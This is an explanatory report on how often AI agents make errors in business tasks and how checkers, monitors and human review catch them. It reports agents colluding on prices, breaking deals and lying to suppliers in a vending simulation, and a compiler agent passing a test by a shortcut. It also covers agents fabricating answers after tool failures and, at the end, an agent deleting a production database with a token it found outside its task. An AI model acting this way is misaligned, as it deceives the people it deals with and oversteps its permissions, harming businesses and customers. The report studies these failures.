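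The researchers also tried a shorter, 50-day version, and no model finished with more than $1 million. They interpret this as weakness at short-term planning. The result may partly reflect timing, because costs come at once while the income they produce can take weeks to arrive.

Final cash is also an incomplete measure of success because it doesn't reflect whether the company still has a business. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left well before the end of their best runs.

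### A vending machine and broken promises

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are hostile. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing simulated vending machines and let them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending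 Machine Simulation* (2026).

The test scored agents by bank balance, so all of this counted as good management. Keeping the price agreements would have been no better legally, because price-fixing between real competitors is generally illegal. Lying to suppliers might also be less profitable in real life. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier versions of Vending-Bench because language models play the suppliers and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe, so they built their own market mostly from fixed rules. An agent's high balance in the vending test may therefore be partly due to gullible simulated suppliers.

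### Whether ordinary review would prevent the damage

Companies that use agents can object that these experiments omit the checks they would build in. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the debate over DELEGATE-52, calls the benchmark a stress test with limited human intervention between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. One of AccountingBench's makers similarly said in the launch discussion that some errors are inevitable but accountants must be able to correct them as they build up.

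The DELEGATE-52 results partly support the objection. Most of the loss came from failures of 10 points or more in a single round trip. If a checker had caught all of these and each retry had succeeded, the three best models would have lost about 4 percent on average instead of 25. That estimate is optimistic because the researchers could compare each document with the original, while a company often has no correct version to compare with.

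A monthly review helps more if it doesn't miss the same errors each time. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong entries a month, and a reviewer with an 80 percent catch rate checks all the books every month, including entries from earlier months.

| Review | Wrong entries left after 12 months |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| Each error has a fresh 80% chance of discovery every month | 25 |
| The reviewer always misses the same 20% of errors | 240 |

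In the second case, the number levels off within a few months, because an error missed in March will probably be found in April or May. In the third, it grows by 20 a month for as long as the agent works. The table excludes any later mistakes that these errors cause.

The objection is weaker against EnterpriseArena, where agents could use the review every month but seldom did. A real company would not normally leave that choice to the agent, since accountants close the books on a fixed schedule. Requiring a monthly close in the simulation would show how much of the gap between the models and the human players came from missing information and how much from poor decisions about when to raise money.

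## Experiments on who or what catches an agent's errors

The examples so far mostly assumed catch rates of 80 or 90 percent, with false alarm rates of 1 or 2 percent. Researchers have measured both rates for several kinds of checker, but mainly on web browsing, office software, programming and exam questions, so the results are only a rough guide to payments. They suggest that checkers can catch 90 percent of errors, but usually with far more false alarms than the examples assumed.

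### Errors that agents put right themselves

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents correct their own mistakes during a task. It uses 1,259 records of agents working with websites, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models independently marked the steps at which each error began, the agent recognised it, and the record showed the problem was gone. Three researchers then checked every annotation and, where the models disagreed, went through the whole run again together.

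The agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8 percent) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8 percent). The two rates are hard to compare because a different agent did the web tasks, and its records had no screenshots that could confirm a recovery. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. In one web task, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the error at the next step, and three steps later it had reopened the airline's site and started again.

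That mistake delayed the agent by only a few steps because it had not yet committed to anything. If an invoice agent picks the wrong supplier and sends the payment in the next step, the money has already moved by the time the agent catches the error two steps later. The agent also needs a sign that something is wrong. The misplaced "SEA" left the departure field visibly empty, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier produces an ordinary confirmation. The 54.8 percent covers only errors that the annotators found. It leaves out any mistake that looked right to both models and all three researchers, so agents probably correct a smaller share of their errors than that.

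Correcting only some of the errors in a run did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. Duan and colleagues also found that after one recovery, agents corrected 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 percent of other errors. They suggest that agents learn from the earlier recovery, but it is equally possible that the agents could already correct that type of error.

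Agents notice a tool's failure far more often when the tool announces it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which researchers made agents' tools fail in different ways. When a tool returned an error message, six models treated it as a problem 91.3 percent of the time. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so 58.8 percent of the time, and they reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where none existed. If noticing counts as a check, then by the earlier formula it multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − c)/(1 − f). This reduces the odds by about 88 percent for error messages but only 44 percent for wrong values. Telling the agents to check after every tool call did not eliminate the difference.

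If one in ten of a tool's replies were faulty, about 1 percent of the replies the agent accepted would be wrong when the faulty replies showed an obvious sign of error, and about 6 percent when they did not.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in 6 to 26 percent of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently gave an answer it had never obtained. A person who reads "the balance is $4,310" cannot tell that the database query failed.

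### Asking a model to look again

A company might ask its agent to review each answer before acting on it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, giving them no outside information about whether their first answers were right.

The results depended on how easily a model could check the answer. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions to such problems are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about three quarters of its wrong answers on this task and changed none of its right ones to wrong ones. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, it fixed 20 percent of its wrong answers but changed 38 percent of its right ones to wrong ones, so its score fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent. Checking an invoice's total resembles the logic task. Deciding which of two similar suppliers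 sent the invoice is closer to the reasoning test, because rereading it gives the model no rule for telling a right answer from a wrong one.

Models may also be less likely to correct their own errors than a user's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own earlier text or in the user's message. Tsui measured the model's "blind spot" by dividing its correction rate for its own errors by its rate for the user's errors and subtracting the result from one. A model that corrects 80 percent of the user's errors but only 28 percent of its own therefore has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

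This simple remedy may work less well on real errors, which are harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known enough to recognize most of their real mistakes.

Outside feedback gives an agent information that a second look at its own work does not, but only about what the feedback measures. In the bookkeeping experiment described earlier, giving models a program's list of differences improved their balance sheets but made them worse at spotting contradictory documents. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also describes a monitor, a second model that compares the agent's claims with what the tools returned. The monitor increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrication.

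### When two models make the same mistake

A second model helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own answers and those of related and unrelated models, across 37 models and nine tests. Models helped most when checking answers from unrelated models and least when checking their own. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the answers they were judging more closely resembled their own solutions.

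Models may miss their own errors for reasons other than favouring their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests models on advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

Using the two best models does not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do, and that models from the same developer also share more. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option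 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on that test, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent, presumably in part because the vote included weaker models.

Suppose the invoice company has a second model process the same 10,000 invoices, and a program flags every invoice where the two models choose different suppliers. Each model is wrong on 100 invoices. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about one invoice, so the comparison would catch at least 99 of the agent's 100 errors.

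Suppose that the second model is also wrong on 50 of those 100 invoices, and that in 87 percent of those cases it chooses the same wrong supplier as the first, as in the legal test. About 44 wrong payments, worth $88,000, then go out unflagged. The catch rate falls from 99 to 56 percent, although neither model is less accurate than before. The figure of 50 is invented, and some of the agreement in the legal test would occur by chance because each question had only a few options. But both models would be likely to confuse suppliers with nearly identical names. A company can measure the overlap by running both models on old invoices with confirmed suppliers.

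### What the checker can see

Model checkers also differ in the evidence they examine. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a checker for agents that use websites. It lists the task's requirements, finds the screenshots most relevant to each, and scores the run against those requirements. The checker in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can also explore the computer after the agent has finished, opening files and querying databases. An agent's log may record an edit to a document without showing whether the agent saved it, so the checker has to open the file to find out.

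| Study and task | Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, web | Older screenshot judge, GPT-4o | 40% | 12% |
| Rosset and colleagues, web | The same judge, GPT-5.2 | 72% | 18% |
| Rosset and colleagues, web | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 92% | 31% |
| Sun and colleagues, desktop | Single judgment of the run's record | 72% | 25% |
| Sun and colleagues, desktop | Program written by a model | 74% | 22% |
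| Sun and colleagues, desktop | VeriCUA | 86% | 29% |

In Sun and colleagues' main tests, Gemini 3 Flash did both the tasks and the checking. VeriCUA still caught more errors than the judge that saw only the record, which suggests that fresh evidence can help a checker considerably even when it runs on the same model as the agent. Some of the gain comes from caution, because VeriCUA declined to decide on 22 percent of the desktop runs and the table counts these as rejections. On phone tasks it did better on both measures, with a catch rate of 92 percent and a false alarm rate of 12 percent.

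The web figures are less precise because only about 18 of the 106 runs seem to have been successful, so a few judgments could change the false alarm rates noticeably. The Universal Verifier did have a similar false alarm rate, 32 percent, on a separate set of 140 runs. Its catch rate on that set was 99 percent, but the researchers had used those runs to develop it, so 92 percent is the better guide.

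On the invoice company's 10,000 payments, with 100 wrong, a checker with the Universal Verifier's error rates would flag 92 wrong payments and about 3,070 right ones. Someone would have to review nearly a third of the month's payments. Such false alarms can be tolerable when the agent can easily retry before the commit, but a human reviewer who finds nothing wrong with 97 percent of the flagged payments may soon stop looking closely.

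### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Companies can also divide a job among several agents and expect them to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight parts, and eight programmers built one part each.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Even treating only 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test group, at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 patients, at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, so the experiment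 measured their priorities as well as their mistakes.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. For two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

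Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records to find out what went wrong. On the sepsis task, programmers tended to stay within their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they knew. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the behaviours explained only about 16 percent of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap.

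The table gives the average gain in the safety score, in percentage points, over an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either. All five models were versions of Claude, so other models may respond differently.

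An invoice process split among agents that read, match and pay has the same weakness, because each agent can do its part correctly while nobody confirms that the company owes the money. The experiment suggests giving one agent that job and the authority to stop a payment.

### Tests written as programs

A program applies the same rule every time, so the quality of its checks depends on the rule. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project from early 2026 that had unusually good rules. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

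Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He writes that the checker must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

The kernel, however, either worked or failed as a whole, so all 16 agents kept fixing the same bug. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in how the new compiler had handled its files, and compiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down further. This let each agent work on a different bug. Few companies have an equally trusted reference for checking which supplier an invoice belongs to, since a system that could supply the right answer would leave the agent little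 to do.

The project also produced an example of an agent satisfying a test without doing all the work. On one common type of processor, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could only produce a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that piece. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass. Carlini says that Claude "simply cheats here". An invoice agent told to make the ledger agree with the bank could do something similar by posting every unexplained payment to a miscellaneous account. One case doesn't show how often agents do this, but the remedy in both is to test for the shortcut as well as the result.

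Ordinary tests are much less thorough. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems scored by automatic tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment was large because the maintainers approved only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

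Some rejections were for poor style, which would matter little in a payment. Others were for changes that broke other code or failed to solve the problem, which the tests had also missed. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt and could not respond to reviewers, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on their ability.

Tests can also reject good work. In an audit of desktop tasks, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found that the test scripts had wrongly failed about 35 runs and wrongly passed none. One agent failed because it saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg" and the script accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests require details that the instructions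 never mention, while others pass incomplete work.

### The errors each checker is built to miss

On the invoice company's payments, each kind of checker would have a predictable gap.

| Checker | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | A payment the bank rejects | A wrong supplier it has no reason to doubt |
| A second model reading the same invoice | A digit the agent misread by chance | A similar name that misleads both models |
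| A model that inspects the ledger and bank records | A payment the agent reported but never sent | A wrong supplier recorded in both places |
| A team without an overall lead | A fault within one agent's part | A fault that only the finished payment reveals |
| A program | A total that does not add up | A credit note, if nobody wrote a rule for it |

Adding a checker helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. A rule that recognises credit notes would stop the systematic error that costs the company $100,000 a month in wrong payments, even if every model reads credit notes as invoices. The supplier with the similar name is harder to catch because it can pass all five checks. Catching it before the commit requires evidence that the agent did not supply, such as a purchase order from the department that bought the goods or a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

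## What studies of agents in real use have found

Studies of agents in real use have no answer key, so they rarely produce an error rate. They measure what people can see, such as how often someone approves an action, how often a checker objects and how much money the business makes.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or on trial, many of them in finance and banking. Among the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said at most ten and 47 percent said fewer than five.

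Such short runs limit how far errors can compound. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right completes ten in a row about 90 percent of the time. The interviews suggest that teams restrict their agents deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 fix the order of tasks in advance, and six let the agent only read data. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each task.

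Human review is the most common way to check agents' work. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74 percent use human review, 52 percent use a language model as a judge and 42 percent use fixed rules, with many combining them. With so few answers, the true share using human review could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 percent. All the interviewed teams that use a model judge also use human review. Typically the judge scores its own confidence, and experts review the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, experts would never see the mistakes the judge makes with high confidence, and a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its mistakes, as in the Princeton tests.

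Fifteen of the 20 teams have no set of test tasks with known answers, so they rely on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Only 39 percent of survey respondents compare their agent with existing software or human work, and the rest cannot tell whether the agent makes more mistakes than the process it replaced. Programming teams can compile and test what an agent writes, but the insurance team gets its feedback much later, from financial losses and delays in patients' approvals.

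The sample favours successful agents because Pan and colleagues looked for working deployments and drew heavily on their own professional networks. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The answers date from 2025, and agents have since taken on longer jobs.

### What one provider's logs contain

Anthropic studied agent autonomy by having Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from the logs of the service through which other companies run Claude in their own software. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the share without human involvement is probably higher than 27 percent.

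The 0.8 percent figure counts tool calls, not jobs, so it can understate how many jobs include an irreversible action. If an agent made 124 calls to read documents and then one to send a payment in every job, only 0.8 percent of its calls would be irreversible, but every job would end in an irreversible action. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files dozens of times in one task. Even a reversible mistake stays in place until someone notices it.

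People supervise complex work less closely than simple work. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Among Claude Code users, newcomers let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. These experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for newer users. The very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds.

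Anthropic interprets the change as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of errors. In about a third of them, users supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The number also excludes any mistakes that users overlook.

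A later study by Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users make about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. With a similar division in an accounts department, people would decide which invoices to pay and the agent would decide which supplier each one came from.

### A checker that vetoes a quarter of the work

Some deployments use automatic checks in place of human ones. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes agents that make similar changes across thousands of software components. Each successful session ends in a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the main code.

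Spotify ranks the possible failures by seriousness. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance. A change that fails the automatic tests wastes an engineer's time. The worst failure is a change that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers have trouble spotting it among thousands of others and it can break live software once merged.

Before an agent can open a pull request, a set of programs checks the formatting, builds the software and runs its tests. If a check fails, the agent receives the relevant error messages and can try again. A language model then compares the finished change with the original instruction. Over thousands of sessions, the model rejected the change in about a quarter, most often because the agent had done more than the instruction asked. The agent corrected its work after about half of these rejections, leaving roughly one session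 in eight with a rejected change it did not fix.

Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so its catch rate and false alarm rate are unknown, and they cannot be worked out from the veto rate. Suppose the judge vetoes a quarter of 1,000 changes. If 200 changes overstep the instruction, and the judge vetoes 190 of those and 60 good ones, it misses 10 bad changes. If 400 overstep, and it vetoes 240 of those and 10 good ones, it misses 160. A corrected change can also be wrong, since it only has to satisfy the same judge. Spotify also gives no rate for the failure it considers worst.

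### A shop with a profit figure

A business can measure outcomes by counting its money, a signal that software lacks. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the role of wholesaler.

The shop run by the agent Claudius lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought many of them to sell at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also turned down $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. The accounts do not show that mistake because no sale took place.

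Profit was a poor guide for the agent, Claudius, because it came late and combined the results of many decisions. When a cube sold below cost, the sale looked like any other at the time, with a satisfied customer and money coming in. Telling Claudius about a mistake did not reliably help either. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

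Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The stock system also began to show what each item had cost, so the agent could notice a loss before agreeing to a sale. The agent could also collect a customer's payment before ordering the goods, though a person still had to make every purchase.

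The models, tools and instructions all changed during this phase, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve its financial decisions, but this probably did little good. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

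Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000. Because the reporters were trying to make the agent fail, the test is weak evidence of how it would perform with ordinary customers. But some people will do the same to an agent that issues refunds to the public.

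### Newer models, more losses

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. In April 2026, a Gemini-based agent called Mona opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month later, Mona had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window. If so, a program that compared each new order with the stock records could have caught the problem before the agent paid.

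*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that a shop run by a Claude-based agent had gone from $100,000 to $60,000 in five months. The agent also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. This error is systematic, but harmless as long as a person carries out the instructions.

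The newest models have also lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help, and all 15 made a loss. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 but made no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have ranked above it. Three days is also very little time for a new business to earn back its advertising.

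These losses are weak evidence about how reliably agents carry out transactions. A shop with few customers can lose money even if it charges every customer correctly, and Andon Labs did not compare the results with those of a human manager running a similar shop. The over-ordering and the cubes sold below cost are better evidence, because they were mistakes whether or not the shop made money.

### A trading agent with and without approval

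*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one agent under two levels of supervision. The agent, also called AllPath, is a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026. It trades US shares and options at live market prices but with simulated money. In a second account, which mirrors the operator's real holdings, the agent can only recommend trades, and the operator places them by hand. The system's only operator is the paper's first author.

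Each trading strategy is a text file containing the reasons for holding a share, rules such as selling everything if the price falls below $170, a level of authorisation, and a status. An ordinary program with no language model compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's condition is met, the program notifies the operator, queues an order for approval, or trades at once, depending on the level of authorisation. It also limits the size and number of orders.

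Every night a language model reviews the day and can propose changes to the reasons and rules in a strategy. It cannot place orders, approve its own proposals, give itself more authority, or switch a strategy on or off. Before a change takes effect, code checks that the original file hasn't changed since the agent worked from it, that the version number has gone up, and that only the reasons and rules differ, but it doesn't check whether the change is wise.

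| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Changes proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Rejected by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator in advance | 2 | – |
| Time from proposal to decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About two minutes at most |

One of the four changes that the operator accepted corrected a silent error. A trading strategy was meant to stop buying Nvidia stock when the holding reached 12 percent of the account. The rule gave the limit as 12, but the system recorded percentages as decimals, so a holding worth 20 percent of the account counted as 0.2 and the limit never applied. No trade would have failed because of this. The agent found the mismatch from the file alone.

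The two vetoes came from a disagreement about when to buy, not from errors of that kind. Prices had risen out of reach of the strategies' buying rules, and the agent proposed to buy closer to the current price. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. Nothing in the proposals would have failed the code checks, and the paper does not show who was right. The operator wrote down this explanation only some weeks after the decisions. Six proposals are too few to generalise from, because two vetoes are compatible with a true veto rate anywhere between about 4 and 78 percent.

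Approval also delayed the orders that needed it by roughly 20 minutes to two hours, according to the agent's own notes, and one sale intended for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038.

After the operator stopped requiring approval for the nightly changes, the agent added 19 new rules over five weeks. The operator later removed 11 of them. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night, so the removals reflect fewer than 11 separate judgements. Zhang concludes that oversight came later instead of disappearing, but the removed rules had been in force for a median of eight days. The true lag may be longer, because the study ended on 2 October, leaving the operator little time to reconsider rules added in late September.

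Zhang cautions that a removal does not prove that a rule was wrong, since the operator may have reorganised the strategy for another reason. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets, so comparing them cannot show which arrangement is safer. The paper does not report the account's returns, and seven and a half weeks would be too short to judge them. A safeguard that would have restored approvals after a large fall in the account's value was never triggered, so it remains untested.

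Throughout, the operator had to approve any change that the agent proposed in conversation. The agent proposed 57 such changes in the second period. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. Many of these changes presumably reflected what the operator had just asked for, so the high approval rate does not show that they were better than the automatic changes. A fairer test would randomly assign each nightly proposal to approval or automatic application during the same weeks, then have someone who does not know the assignments judge the results.

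### Errors that looked normal on every screen

AllPath's most instructive failures had nothing to do with the quality of its trading rules. One left four strategies unprotected for days:

1. Each strategy had a stop-loss, a rule that sells a share if its price falls too far.
2. All four files had the status "draft", and the program that watches prices looks only at "active" strategies.
3. The web pages displayed the drafts just like strategies that the program was watching.
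4. The stop-losses were therefore never in force. The program raised no alarm, because skipping drafts was what it was supposed to do.
5. The operator eventually found the problem by hand, and added a permanent "not monitored" label to every page that shows such a strategy.

In the other case, the system recorded trades that never happened:

1. The program sent orders for options while the market was closed.
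2. The broker's computer replied with the standard code for a successful request, but without an order number.
3. The program looked only at the code and logged the orders as submitted.
4. Each order came from a rule that could be used only once, so the program marked five rules as spent. They would not act again until the operator reset them.
5. The operator discovered the mistake while reading the log. The software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

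Both faults were in the ordinary software around the model, so a more capable model would not have prevented them. Requiring approval for the nightly changes would not have prevented them either, because neither fault came from a nightly change. The invoice company could have almost the same problem as the second fault if its software marked an invoice as paid after a bank reply that contained no payment reference. Reconciliation should reveal the missing payment.

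Zhang's main list of incidents includes six from live operation, three caught by code and three by the operator. The code caught a missing program, a non-numeric price, and an analysis it could not read. The operator caught the two errors above and a page that showed the time of an order as the time of the trade, which caused a 17-hour misunderstanding. In this small sample, the operator caught the failures that produced plausible output, while the code caught those that produced malformed output. A reviewer who tried to break the software had found 13 further faults before they reached the live system.

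### Errors nobody has found

AllPath's operator could find errors by reading the log of a personal account, but nobody at the invoice company is likely to read through 10,000 payments a month that way. Survey respondents can report only the failures they know about, and teams whose agents failed badly may have shut them down before the survey. A provider can't tell from its logs whether a payment went to the right supplier.

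A company can estimate how many payment errors it has missed by having two people check the same payments separately. Suppose the first person finds 20 wrong payments and the second finds 15, with ten in common. The second person found half of the errors the first person found, which suggests that the second person's 15 are about half of all the errors, or about 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

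The estimate holds only if the two people miss errors independently. If both rely on the same faulty ledger, the estimate will be too low. Another method is to plant invoices with known faults and count how many get through. This measures the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Neither Spotify nor Zhang reports using either method.

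## Incident reports and official inquiries

Reports of failures by AI agents usually come from the people who suffered the damage or from companies whose products contributed to it. Regulators, auditors and courts work more slowly but can demand documents, and they have established the losses caused by several older automated systems.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described the deletion while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave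 the view of Railway, the company that hosted the database, after the recovery. Together they give this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
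3. To send the command it needed a token, a kind of password that one program uses to give orders to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
4. The token also carried authority over everything in the account, including the deletion of volumes.
5. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

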